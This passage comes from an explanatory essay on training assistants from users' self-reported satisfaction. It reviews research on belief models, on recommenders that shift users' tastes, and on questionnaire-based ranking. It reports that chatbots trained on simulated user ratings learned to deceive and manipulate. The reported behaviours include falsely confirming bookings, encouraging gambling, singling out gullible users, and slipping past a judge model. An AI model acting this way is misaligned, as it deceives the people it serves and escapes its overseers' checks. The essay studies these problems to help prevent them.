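In their notation, the ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, where the matrix B represents the belief function and the matrix Γ sums state rewards into run values. A user whose values differed from G by any element of this set would give exactly the same feedback, so more data can't resolve the ambiguity. If the set contains only zero, the developer recovers G up to the constant.

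In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the user considers the two cases equally likely, a reward function that adds 100 to one kind of success and subtracts 100 from the other fits the feedback as well as the true one. If the extra 100 goes to success with error messages switched off, the agent learns to switch them off, even though the developer's model of the user is correct.

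The NumPy example has none. A quiet success leaves the same log as stopping early, but the developer can work out the value of stopping early from other logs that have only one explanation. The developer can then find the value of a quiet success by subtraction.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where standard training had failed to find the best policy. Training with the correct belief function found it in three. The failure was a CUDA case, and the researchers attribute one of the successes to luck because ambiguity remained there too. The "human" in these tests was a formula that produced choice probabilities, so the results confirm the algebra but aren't evidence about people.

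They also prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a small error in B causes only a small error in the inferred G. This is encouraging because, in the leaks described earlier, errors in the user model led the reward to favour flattery. But the bound on the error in G includes a factor that grows large when the feedback barely distinguishes one set of values from another. The error in B must also be small for every possible observation, including messages that no assistant has sent yet.

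Messages are a problem for the theory in general. Lang and colleagues assume that what the person sees depends on the state of the world, not directly on the agent's actions, and they set aside cases such as an AI asset manager that falsely assures a client of gains. A developer could count messages as part of the state, but B would then have to specify what the user believes after each possible message, which is most of what the developer wanted to know about persuasion.

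### Beliefs about features

Nobody assigns a probability to every possible week. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether the tap works, and that they value a run by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Their *human belief model* has four parts:

- a list of features
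- how strongly each feature is present in each run
- how strongly the person believes each feature to be present after each observation
- any restrictions on the weights that the developer knows in advance

The person's rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by its weight. Lang and Forré assume that the person can give this rating as a number, which is closer to the Sunday question than a choice between two runs would be.

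In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. If the developer knows how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction each story contains, the ratings give four equations that can be solved for Alice's four weights. These are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral instruction, so she likes non-linear plots and dislikes rule-breaking.

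A belief model is *complete* if all the weights that fit the ratings and respect the known restrictions assign the same value to any given run. This holds if the feature strengths of any run can be written as a weighted sum of the strengths that the evaluator believes are present after various observations. For instance, if an evaluator never notices security holes in code, their ratings fit a reward for security holes just as well as a penalty. Adding one program in which the evaluator notices the hole makes the model complete, even if they still miss the hole in another program, but the developer needs to know which holes they saw.

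In the Sunday example, this approach gives a different design from the path-specific one, because it uses the user's report to estimate the weights and not as the reward itself. Suppose the report rises by 2 when the plumber fixes the tap, and also by 2 when the assistant falsely claims that somebody has fixed it. A developer who knows what the user believed both times concludes that a working tap is worth 2. The developer then applies that weight to what actually happened, so the assistant earns 2 for a working tap and nothing for the claim.

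Unlike the help-path formula, this design would credit the assistant for correcting a pension error that the user never notices, provided other reports had shown what such corrections are worth. It needs an independent record of what happened, as the arrow-by-arrow design does. The weights also have to stay fixed. If the developer keeps re-estimating them from new reports with an outdated model of the user's beliefs, the assistant can again increase its reward by making false claims.

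### A model broad enough to contain the real one

A developer is unlikely to know even which features a given user cares about, so Lang and Forré look for a model that can stand in for the user's exact belief model. One belief model *covers* another if, for every set of weights allowed in the second, the first has a set of weights that gives the same value to every run and the same rating to every observation. They prove that if a model is complete and covers the user's real belief model, any weights that fit the user's ratings give the true values, so the developer doesn't need to know the real model.

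A covering model is at least as ambiguous as the model it covers. For example, suppose a robot hand on a two-by-two grid has to press a button. The person watches from below, so they can't tell how far away the hand and the button are, and they don't care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored. A covering model that requires equal rewards for rotated and mirrored scenes is complete. One that drops this requirement also covers the person's model, but the ratings can't rule out a reward for pressing in one position and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image.

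For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest having foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, represent both the features of a run and the person's beliefs about them. Covering holds if a linear translation turns the model's features into the person's, and the same translation turns the model's version of the person's beliefs into their actual beliefs. Lang and Forré are hopeful because researchers already use sparse autoencoders to translate a language model's internal activity linearly into concepts that people recognise. This evidence is more relevant to the first condition than to the second. A language model may well represent whether the tap works, but the second condition also requires it to represent that this particular user, having read this particular message, thinks the tap works.

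Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and leave testing it to future work. The number of ratings it needs could also be a problem. If a model has 10,000 features that vary independently, and the developer knows nothing about their weights in advance, completeness requires at least 10,000 ratings. A user who answers once a week gives 52 a year, so the developer would have to pool ratings from many users, who differ in both what they value and what they believe.

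### Following a belief through a conversation

Modelling a user's beliefs requires finding out how messages change them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked people's beliefs while a language model argued with them. Participants first rated their agreement with a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the opposite side, usually over four turns, and in most of the study participants rated the claim again after each of its messages. The researchers analysed 255 conversations across several versions of the experiment.

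They grouped 84 of the belief traces by shape. In 44 of them, the belief hardly moved, ending on average about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. In the other 40, it moved about 44 points, with a large early shift that partly reversed later. An average over all participants would describe neither group well.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person around a Bayesian network, a graph of related beliefs with probabilities attached. Each of 27 claims has its own network, with three or four supporting beliefs on average. A language model splits each incoming message into separate arguments and scores how relevant each one is, whether it supports or opposes the belief, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority. The program adjusts the relevant probabilities by amounts that depend on those scores and on the kind of appeal that works on this simulated person. A language model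 then writes the reply. This method assumes that persuasion works by changing a few beliefs that the designers listed beforehand.

The human conversations test the simulation. A language model rated how human each conversation looked, and gave the network-based simulation 81.3 out of 100, real people 80.0, and an ordinary language model playing a person 64.7. Predicting particular people is a harder test. For a single claim, 76 participants also reported their supporting beliefs before and after, and the researchers compared each simulation with people who had started from similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for the ordinary language model, and 0.151 when they used another person's answers as the prediction. They call this a pilot signal because the gaps are so small. Another person's answers are also a weak baseline, because individuals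 vary.

The clearest difference appeared when the persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false. Repetition moved the network-based person less than GPT-5's arguments did, but it moved the ordinary language model more. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition took the language model's belief from 3% to 92%, while real arguments left it at 3%. The network's resistance to repetition is plausible, but Moore and colleagues didn't try the repetitive persuader on people. If they are right that restating a claim doesn't persuade people, a developer who used an ordinary language model as the user model would badly misjudge which messages work through persuasion.

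Even the better simulation covers only single conversations about debatable claims. Moore and colleagues say that it does not aim to capture trust between people, threats to a person's identity, or many other social and emotional influences. They also warn that repeated questions may affect the answers. Their tests did not cover a user's beliefs about their own week after a year with the same assistant.

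### When the same beliefs give different reports

In the theory of Lang and colleagues, and Lang and Forré's version of it, a person who holds the same beliefs about two weeks gives both the same rating. The survey evidence suggests that mood, the preceding question and the person's use of the scale can make the ratings differ. A developer who fits a belief model to real reports will attribute these differences to other causes.

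Suppose a few jokes before the question raise the user's report by 0.3 without changing what the user believes about the week. If jokes are on the list of features, the developer overestimates their value to the user by 0.3. The assistant is then rewarded by that amount for telling them, so the reward credits the cheering path again, mistaking its effect for a preference that the user doesn't have. If jokes aren't on the list, the developer attributes the 0.3 to whatever tends to happen in the same weeks as jokes.

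A user who consistently rates high or low does less harm, because the order of that user's weights stays the same, though the habit distorts the weights once the developer pools users. A change in the user's standards is worse, because both versions of the theory treat the person's values as fixed. If the assistant raises the user's ratings by talking about what deserves a ten, the developer will attribute the rise to something else that happened that week.

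Lang and colleagues call the person in their theory stateless. They contrast this with Kausik and colleagues (2024), whose evaluator has a hidden state, much like an emotional state, that changes over time and affects their choices. Adding such a state to the belief model would let it represent mood, but the developer would then have to estimate the user's mood, beliefs and values from one number a week.

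## Experiments in which the users are simulated

A developer who simulates the users doesn't have to estimate their moods and beliefs, because the program specifies them. The developer can train a system on a proposed reward and then look up exactly how the training affected the users. The usefulness of the result depends on who wrote the simulated users and what they included.

No published experiment with simulated users seems to have used a question like the Sunday one. The closest experiments reward a system for what simulated users choose from a feed, or for ratings given by language models playing users.

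### Tastes that grow with whatever the user sees

A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second way using a small artificial news site.

Each type of user has a level of interest in each type of article, which sets the chance of a click, and a level of loyalty, which sets how often users of that type visit. At every step the program draws a user, the recommender puts an article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Loyalty then rises or falls depending on how interested the user was in the top article, and interest in that article's topic always goes up. The rule that interest always goes up comes from research on fake news, in which seeing a story once made people rate it as more accurate.

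Krueger and colleagues wrote both rules and stress that the users change by construction. They wanted to know whether the training method affects how much the users change.

Their recommender was a small neural network that learned only from the current click, so its training did not reward it for influencing a user's future tastes. They then added population-based training, which ran twenty recommenders in parallel. After every ten steps, it replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth and randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. A recommender becomes more accurate when its users become more predictable, so this selection could favor recommenders that made their users more predictable.

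With this selection step, accuracy rose faster, but the users' tastes also changed faster and ended up further from where they began. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type still visited. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, while less accurate ones caused less drift than recommenders trained without selection. The results held as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

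A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that selection can bring back an incentive that the basic training method hides. A program plays a repeated game against its past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round's reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did, but with population-based training and a large population it often learned to.

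This happened even when selection took place after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation, since a program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round and is now receiving the point for that. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, showed a similar problem without any selection. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

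Some designs try to keep an assistant short-sighted, for example by crediting each step only with the approval it gets at that step. Suppose a developer trains several versions of an assistant this way, releases them all, and after three months keeps the one with the highest ratings. That choice rewards a version for making its users easier to please, even though no training step did.

### Scoring a recommender on tastes it didn't change

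Farquhar and colleagues reused this artificial site to test their path-specific objective. They treated the users' tastes as the delicate state and loyalty as part of the robust state. Each experiment used 10 user types, 10 article types and 20 copies of the site, and ran for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. At each step, loyalty changed at a rate of 0.03 and tastes at 0.003.

They applied the objective at the selection step. Each recommender still learned from the clicks it received. But when the program chose which recommenders to copy, it scored each one by the clicks it would have got from users whose tastes had followed a baseline. They tried three baselines:

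- tastes frozen as they were at the start
- tastes as they would have developed if the recommender had picked articles at random
- tastes in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step

Each baseline slowed the drift by a similar amount with little loss of accuracy. The random-recommender baseline did slightly better than the others. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed as fast as before, as the designers intended.

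The path-specific score takes away the reward for causing drift, but users' tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because a simulated user's interest in a topic rises whenever they see it. An accurate recommender causes more, since it keeps showing the same topic to the same user. The experiment can't show whether the remaining drift is harmful, because Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know which changes in taste would be desirable.

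Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves every recommender to a different copy of the site at each step. A recommender that makes one set of users more predictable therefore leaves the benefit to whichever recommender comes next. In the repeated game, this reduced cooperation almost to its level under ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten programs and selection after every round. Context swapping did not work well on the news site.

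Farquhar and colleagues saw the same failure in their own runs. Context swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift in users' tastes. But recommenders that had served many different users eventually became more accurate, and tastes then drifted more. The researchers point out that each recommender returns to the same users after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive to influence them but doesn't remove it. The copies of the site also become less alike over time, so they no longer give a good estimate of how a given set of users would have developed without the recommender.

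Farquhar and colleagues calculated the random-recommender baseline by running the same two rules that drive the simulated users. Developers of real assistants don't have such rules for their users. The frozen baseline did nearly as well without a rule for how tastes change, which is encouraging. But all three baselines use the exact rule by which a taste turns into a click. In the Sunday example, that corresponds to knowing exactly how a user's beliefs and mood produce the number.

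### A user model learned from choices

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a more realistic setup for the designer. They wrote a set of simulated users by hand to serve as the true users. They then trained a separate user model only on what the recommender offered and what the user picked, which is the data a real platform would have.

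For the true users, a taste is a direction on a circle, and so is an item. The closer the two directions are, the better the item suits the user. A feed is a mixture of items, and the user picks one according to this rule:

chance of picking an item ∝ (its share of the feed) × exp(β × how well it suits the user)

β measures how consistently users pick what suits them. It varies with the user's taste, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users with tastes near 270° are therefore the most predictable, and a recommender can get the most engagement from them. Every user's taste starts near 130°.

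The rule for how tastes change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. Simulated users expect future feeds to contain mostly what was most common in the last one, and they move toward tastes they expect those feeds to satisfy. A recommender can therefore shift users' tastes by filling the feed with one kind of item. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a recommender that plans ahead would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and that not every real setting will be like this.

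The learned user model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. Of 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, 7,500 were used for training and the rest for checking. Given a history, the model guesses the user's present taste, and the choice rule turns that guess into a prediction of what the user will pick next. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the actual choices, without giving it the users' true tastes.

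Carroll and colleagues gave the model the choice rule. They argue that working out tastes from choices would be too difficult without it or some other assumption. They still assume less than the earlier studies they know of, including the news site study above, which also assume that the designer knows how tastes change.

The 10,000 histories were also unusually informative. Half came from a recommender that picked narrow feeds at random. The other half came from one that showed an even mixture 80% of the time and a random narrow feed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues expect real platforms to have data from many different recommenders too. But a company's logs mostly come from systems designed to please people, and such logs may contain little about what users are like without such a system.

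### What counts as a harmless change

Carroll and colleagues picked two reference points, which they call safe shifts, and treated a large departure from them as suspicious. They didn't try to define which changes in taste are bad. The reference points are the user's initial taste and the taste the user would have developed with a random recommender, which they call the natural shift. Ideally they would have used the tastes of someone who could see all the content and choose freely. They used a random feed instead because it at least removes the recommender's influence.

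Users' tastes on this site shift naturally. With a random recommender, they drifted toward 80°, while both the short-sighted and the long-horizon recommenders pushed them toward 270°.

Each recommender's score has three parts. The first, engagement, measures how well the items users picked suited their tastes at the time. The other two measure how well the same items suited the users' starting tastes and their natural tastes, respectively. An ordinary recommender trains only on engagement, while a penalised one trains on the sum of all three parts, weighted equally.

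The two added parts resemble two of Farquhar and colleagues' baselines, but the reward works differently. Engagement by current tastes is still part of the sum, so the recommender still gains something by shifting tastes. The penalty outweighs that gain but doesn't remove it. The items are also chosen by the real user, with their current tastes. If those tastes have moved, the user picks things that their earlier self wouldn't have liked, and the score falls. This gives the recommender a reason to hold people close to the reference points. Under such a reward, the user who joined a choir and changed a little would lower the assistant's score. Carroll and colleagues are aware of the problem and say that they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

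The table gives the scores when each recommender trained directly on the true users, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items by starting tastes | Same items by natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
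| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, by leading users to things that had no value by their starting tastes and negative value by their natural tastes. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05. But the penalised recommender was trained to maximise this total, so a high total shows only that the training worked. Whether the users were better off depends on whether the two reference points were good ones.

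### Where the learned model went wrong

No company could train a recommender on the true users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained recommenders using only the learned user model. They evaluated these recommenders twice, once with the learned model's estimates and once with the true users.

| Trained in the learned model | Engagement | By starting tastes | By natural tastes | Total |
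|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, estimated | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| No penalty, true | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Penalised, estimated | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |
| Penalised, true | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

For the recommender without a penalty, the learned model estimated the total at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. A developer with only the learned model would have thought this recommender much less harmful than it was.

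The estimate of engagement was almost exactly right, but the estimate by natural tastes was too high by 3.31 points, out of a total error of 3.81. This makes sense because engagement shows up in what users pick, so the training data can correct a bad estimate of it, whereas nobody observes what a user's tastes would have been with a different recommender. In a separate test, Carroll and colleagues found that their model was somewhat worse at predicting those tastes than at predicting a user's next taste. They put this down to rough estimates of the starting tastes and to the need to predict behaviour under a recommender different from the one in the data.

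Path-specific objectives rely on the same kind of quantity, the value a delicate variable would have had under the default action. In one case this is the user's taste under a random recommender, and in the other it is the Sunday mood without the jokes. So the learned model was least reliable at estimating the quantity that is central to a path-based reward.

The method infers a user's starting tastes from the choices the user makes while the recommender is training, and works out the natural tastes from there. This breaks Farquhar and colleagues' requirement that a baseline must not depend on anything the action affects. A recommender could in principle gain by steering a user's early choices so that the model infers starting tastes that are easier to satisfy. The scores show no sign that the penalised recommender learned to do this, since the model estimated the recommender's score by natural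 tastes at 4.41, close to the true 4.43. But the recommender practised for only ten steps at a time with six feeds to choose from, and a language model that writes its own messages has far more ways to steer someone.

The learned model did rank the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, as the true users did. Carroll and colleagues take this as initial evidence that a developer could use such a model to train and compare recommenders without observing anybody's preferences. However, the true difference between the two totals was large, at about 12 points, and the errors made it look about 4 points smaller. If the true difference had been 3 points, errors of the same size would have put the worse recommender first.

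In a closer comparison, the learned model ranked two penalised recommenders in the wrong order. One had trained inside the learned model and the other on the true users. The learned model gave the first a slightly higher total (15.15 to 14.87), but the second was better by the true scores (16.05 to 15.52). A developer choosing between two reasonable versions of an assistant would face a close comparison like this more often than an easier one.

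### Giving the model the wrong choice rule

Since the learned model depends on the choice rule, Carroll and colleagues also tested it with a wrong rule. They gave it a different curve for β, so its assumptions about how consistently users with various tastes pick what suits them were wrong. Its estimates of users' tastes stayed close to those of an ideal calculation that used all the true rules, but they got worse when the researchers moved the curve further from the true one.

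In the simulations, a worse choice rule also led to worse predictions of what users would pick. A developer with several candidate rules could therefore check each one's predictions against real choices and keep the rule that predicts best.

The test was fairly mild because the wrong rule had the same form as the right one, with only β changed, and choices still depended only on the feed and the user's taste. No curve for β would fit a user who clicks on cheerful things when sad. The test also covered only estimates of tastes, so it doesn't show how a wrong rule would affect a recommender trained on the penalised reward.

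A model can predict a user's choices well and still be wrong about the user's tastes because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, several different beliefs about those tastes can imply exactly the same choices. In their experiments the model learned roughly the right belief, which they attribute to the mathematical form they chose for its estimates. They could check this only because they had programmed the simulated users. If real users reported their satisfaction each Sunday, a developer could find that a model predicts next week's number well and still not know whether mood or belief produced it.

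### Ratings from language models

Williams and colleagues simulated the users with language models, so a chatbot could influence them with ordinary messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the users' follow-up messages and gave their ratings, except in one setting where its ratings weren't realistic enough and GPT-4o-mini gave them instead.

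To simulate a user, a language model is given a short instruction to judge how the user would rate the latest message from 1 to 10, with a clause about what this user wants. In the overspending scenario, for example, some users would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The simulated users have no variables for mood or belief, so the language model supplies the rest of their inner workings.

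The program treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. It trained the chatbot toward the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the new chatbot. The false booking confirmation described earlier came from one of four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a problem such as gambling and wants to carry on | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
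| Booking | Wants a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool failed | To claim success, ignore the error, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The safety-trained chatbot mostly behaved well at the start, though it sometimes gave bad advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same with three sizes of another model, Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

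### Two users in a hundred

In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues consider that unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement. They therefore mixed in users who rate sensibly. When only 2% of users were gameable, meaning they could give a harmful message a good rating, the chatbot still learned to encourage those users' bad habits while treating the rest properly. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrank.

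The chatbot had notes about each user, and for the gameable ones these implied that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. That may seem like too much help, so the researchers tried other clues:

- When the only difference in the notes was whether the user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned the pattern faster. Williams and colleagues suspect that the description of someone as gullible made the safety-trained model more careful.
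- With no notes and only faint clues in the opening message, the chatbot had trouble telling users apart in a single exchange but none when it had two.
- With identical openings, the chatbot could learn who it was talking to only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

It isn't enough for a developer's user model to be right about most users. Suppose flattery raises the satisfaction report by 3 points for 2% of users and has no effect on the others. The average effect is 0.06 points, which an ordinary trial would miss, and a user model with no arrow for flattery would fit the data very well. An assistant that can recognise the 2% would still gain 3 points by flattering each of them, unless the reward blocks that path for those users.

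Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through them, and the scores often didn't change. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbots scored no differently from the original model.

### Safety training and a second model as judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which models the user. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the chatbot look safer.

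The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. These often helped, but none was clearly the best.

In therapy talk and on political questions, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still picked up harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk the user out of it, for instance by raising doubts about the destination. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

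Some of this would also apply to deducting points for flattery in a transcript. A judge can only penalise flattery it recognises in the text, so training moves the chatbot toward forms the judge misses. Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help much either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its thoughts before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

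### Users who have no week

Williams and colleagues didn't test a path-specific reward, and most of their settings couldn't test one properly. In therapy talk, the conversation ends after one reply, which the user rates. The program doesn't simulate the user's experience of following the advice, so a user who hears that more gambling is a good idea never loses any money. A reward for the help path would be constant here and wouldn't favour any reply over another. In the booking setting, the program does simulate an experience, but it never varies because the booking tool always fails.

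In the setting with advice about a harmful action, a second model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program decides at random with that probability. The researchers wrote the scenario so that users who go ahead have a good time, and these users later give higher ratings. The message affects what the user believes and then what they do, which leads to a pleasant experience and a good rating. Advice to join a choir raises ratings by the same route. A reward that credits every effect through experience would therefore also credit the chatbot for talking someone into gambling on a day when they happened to win.

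Williams and colleagues admit that a tool that always fails and a harmful act that always turns out well are unrealistic. They wanted to show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, and they don't claim to know how often it would. They also argue that manipulation can emerge even if only a small minority of real people rate in these ways. In support they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which chatbots trained on human evaluators' judgements learned to mislead those evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable, so their experiments provide little evidence about an assistant that someone talks to for a year.

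### Changing one rule

A simulation can show whether a reward design works when the user model is right, as Farquhar and colleagues' test did. It can also measure how much harm a particular mistake in the user model does, if the researchers give the designer a model that differs from how the simulated users behave. Carroll and colleagues came closest to doing this, and their 3.81 points is one such measurement.

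Researchers could do the same for the Sunday question by simulating users whose mood adds a few tenths of a standard deviation to the report, an effect the survey experiments don't rule out. They would give the developer a causal model that omits the arrow from mood to report. They could then train an assistant that is free to write its own messages, and measure how much it learns to cheer users up.

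These experiments would not show whether the simulated users resemble people. On the artificial news site, a user's interest in a topic rises every time they see it. If Krueger and colleagues had assumed that people get bored, repeatedly showing a user their favourite topic would have reduced their interest in it, and an accurate recommender might have had to keep changing topics. Either assumption can be simulated, so we would have to observe real readers to learn which is closer to the truth.

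## Evidence from recommender systems with real users

Some video platforms already train their recommender systems on what users say about their own satisfaction. They ask a small share of viewers about the video they are watching and use the answers to decide what everyone sees next. This question is narrower than the Sunday question because it covers only one video.

### Training on a questionnaire

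Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows some viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the player. They can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains on the answers. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on it less than 2% of the time, so the company gets fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

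The ranker, the model that orders candidate videos for each viewer, learns mostly from behaviour such as watch time. Mixing in one questionnaire answer per 10,000 views would hardly affect it. Li and colleagues therefore add a small branch to the ranker that learns only from the questionnaire. They pair videos that got different answers, and the branch learns to give the better-rated one a higher score. Training the branch doesn't change the rest of the ranker, or vice versa.

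The answers influence the ranker through another training step, which the researchers adapted from a method for training chatbots on human preferences. For each pair of videos, this step trains the ranker to favour the better-rated one, and adjusts the ranker more when it favours that video less strongly than the branch does. Viewers see only the ranker's ordering.

Kuaishou tested this for seven days on 5.1% of its traffic, in two parts of its service. The figures are changes relative to the existing system.

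| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Li and colleagues take this as a sign of sustained value to users. A week is a short time to judge that, and longer watch time is equally consistent with a good service and a compulsive one.

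The design treats each answer as the viewer's true satisfaction and doesn't model what produced it. Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire by comparing the answers with behaviour. Viewers who chose "satisfied" had engaged with that video more than they usually did, and viewers who chose "dissatisfied" had engaged less. This is some evidence that viewers don't answer at random. The comparison doesn't separate approved causal paths from unapproved ones, because a video that flatters its viewers could raise both their engagement and their reported satisfaction.

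### Who answers

Most people who see a questionnaire ignore it, and those who respond may not be typical. TikTok tried to correct for this. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe two questionnaires in TikTok's feed. One asks whether the viewer liked a recent video, and the other asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. A model learns to predict each answer from features of the viewer and the video. The ranker weights each prediction, adds it to the video's other scores, and shows the 8 to 10 videos with the highest totals.

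A second model predicts who will submit an answer, and one of its most useful inputs is how many questionnaires the viewer has submitted before. TikTok then weights each answer:

weight = 1 / (predicted chance that this viewer answers)

An answer from someone with a 10% chance of responding counts as 10 answers, and one from someone with a 1% chance counts as 100, so the few reluctant viewers who respond also represent the many who don't.

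The weighting improved the predictions. For the question about liking a video, the chance that the model scored a random viewer who gave the answer above a random viewer who didn't rose from 74% to 77%. Among the quarter of viewers least likely to respond, it rose from 71% to 86%, but Yu and colleagues could check this only on those who had responded, since the others gave no answers to compare with the predictions. The average prediction for this question went from 6% too high to 5% too low, so its error shrank only slightly.

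In live tests, the share of answers calling a video sexually suggestive fell by 1.44%, and the share calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%. When Yu and colleagues applied the same weights to the test results, the share of "sexually suggestive" answers fell by 3.9%, though their wording leaves some doubt about what they compared it with. If the figures are comparable, changing how much reluctant viewers count nearly triples the measured benefit. After the launch, viewers also used the dislike button 2.57% less and the report button 1.75% less. Anyone can use those buttons, so the improvement probably wasn't just a change in who filled in questionnaires.

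The weights work only if viewers who answer hold the same opinions as viewers with the same recorded features who don't answer. This assumption fails if people respond mainly when something annoys them. Yu and colleagues also say that some people may answer at random, a problem they leave to future work.

If the reward is based on reports, the user model therefore also needs a variable for whether the user answers. Mood, beliefs and the system's action probably all affect this variable directly. A system that can influence whether users answer can raise measured satisfaction without making anyone more satisfied.

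Suppose 500 satisfied and 500 dissatisfied viewers see the question, and 2% of each group respond. Ten of the 20 answers are "satisfied". If the system then changes what it shows people so that 3% of the satisfied group and 1% of the dissatisfied group respond, 15 of the 20 answers are "satisfied". The measured share has risen from 50% to 75%, although the overall response rate is still 2% and nobody likes their videos any better. Weights like TikTok's would not help unless the recorded features differed between the two groups. Otherwise the model predicts a 2% chance of responding for everyone, and every answer gets a weight of 50.

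A ranker could easily improve its survey results by changing who answers. Kuaishou surveys viewers only after they have watched for at least seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so a ranker that served unhappy viewers videos they skip immediately would collect few bad answers from them. In a live test, Li and colleagues found that the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied answers rose by about 1.6%, but they don't report the share of viewers who responded. A rise in the satisfied viewers' response rate from 2.00% to 2.03% would be enough to produce that increase. I doubt that this explains the result, because forwards and likes rose too.

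Kuaishou's training step compares only videos that already have questionnaire answers, so it doesn't reward the ranker for changing who responds. But a company that tries several rankers and keeps the one with the best questionnaire results does reward changing who responds, much as selection did on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site.

An assistant could mention the Sunday question warmly after a good week and leave it out after a bad one. The developer then has to decide how to score a missing answer. If a skipped week counts as the user's usual answer, the assistant gains when unhappy users skip. If it counts as zero, the assistant gains by nagging users to answer. Having a separate program ask the question helps here too, provided the assistant can't mention it, although a user worn out by a bad week might still skip it.

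### From content to mood

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether changing what 689,003 people saw on Facebook changed their emotions. They removed positive posts from some people's feeds and negative posts from others'. According to Scientific American's *Facebook Emotions Are Contagious*, the experiment ran for one week in January 2012 on randomly chosen people who used Facebook in English.

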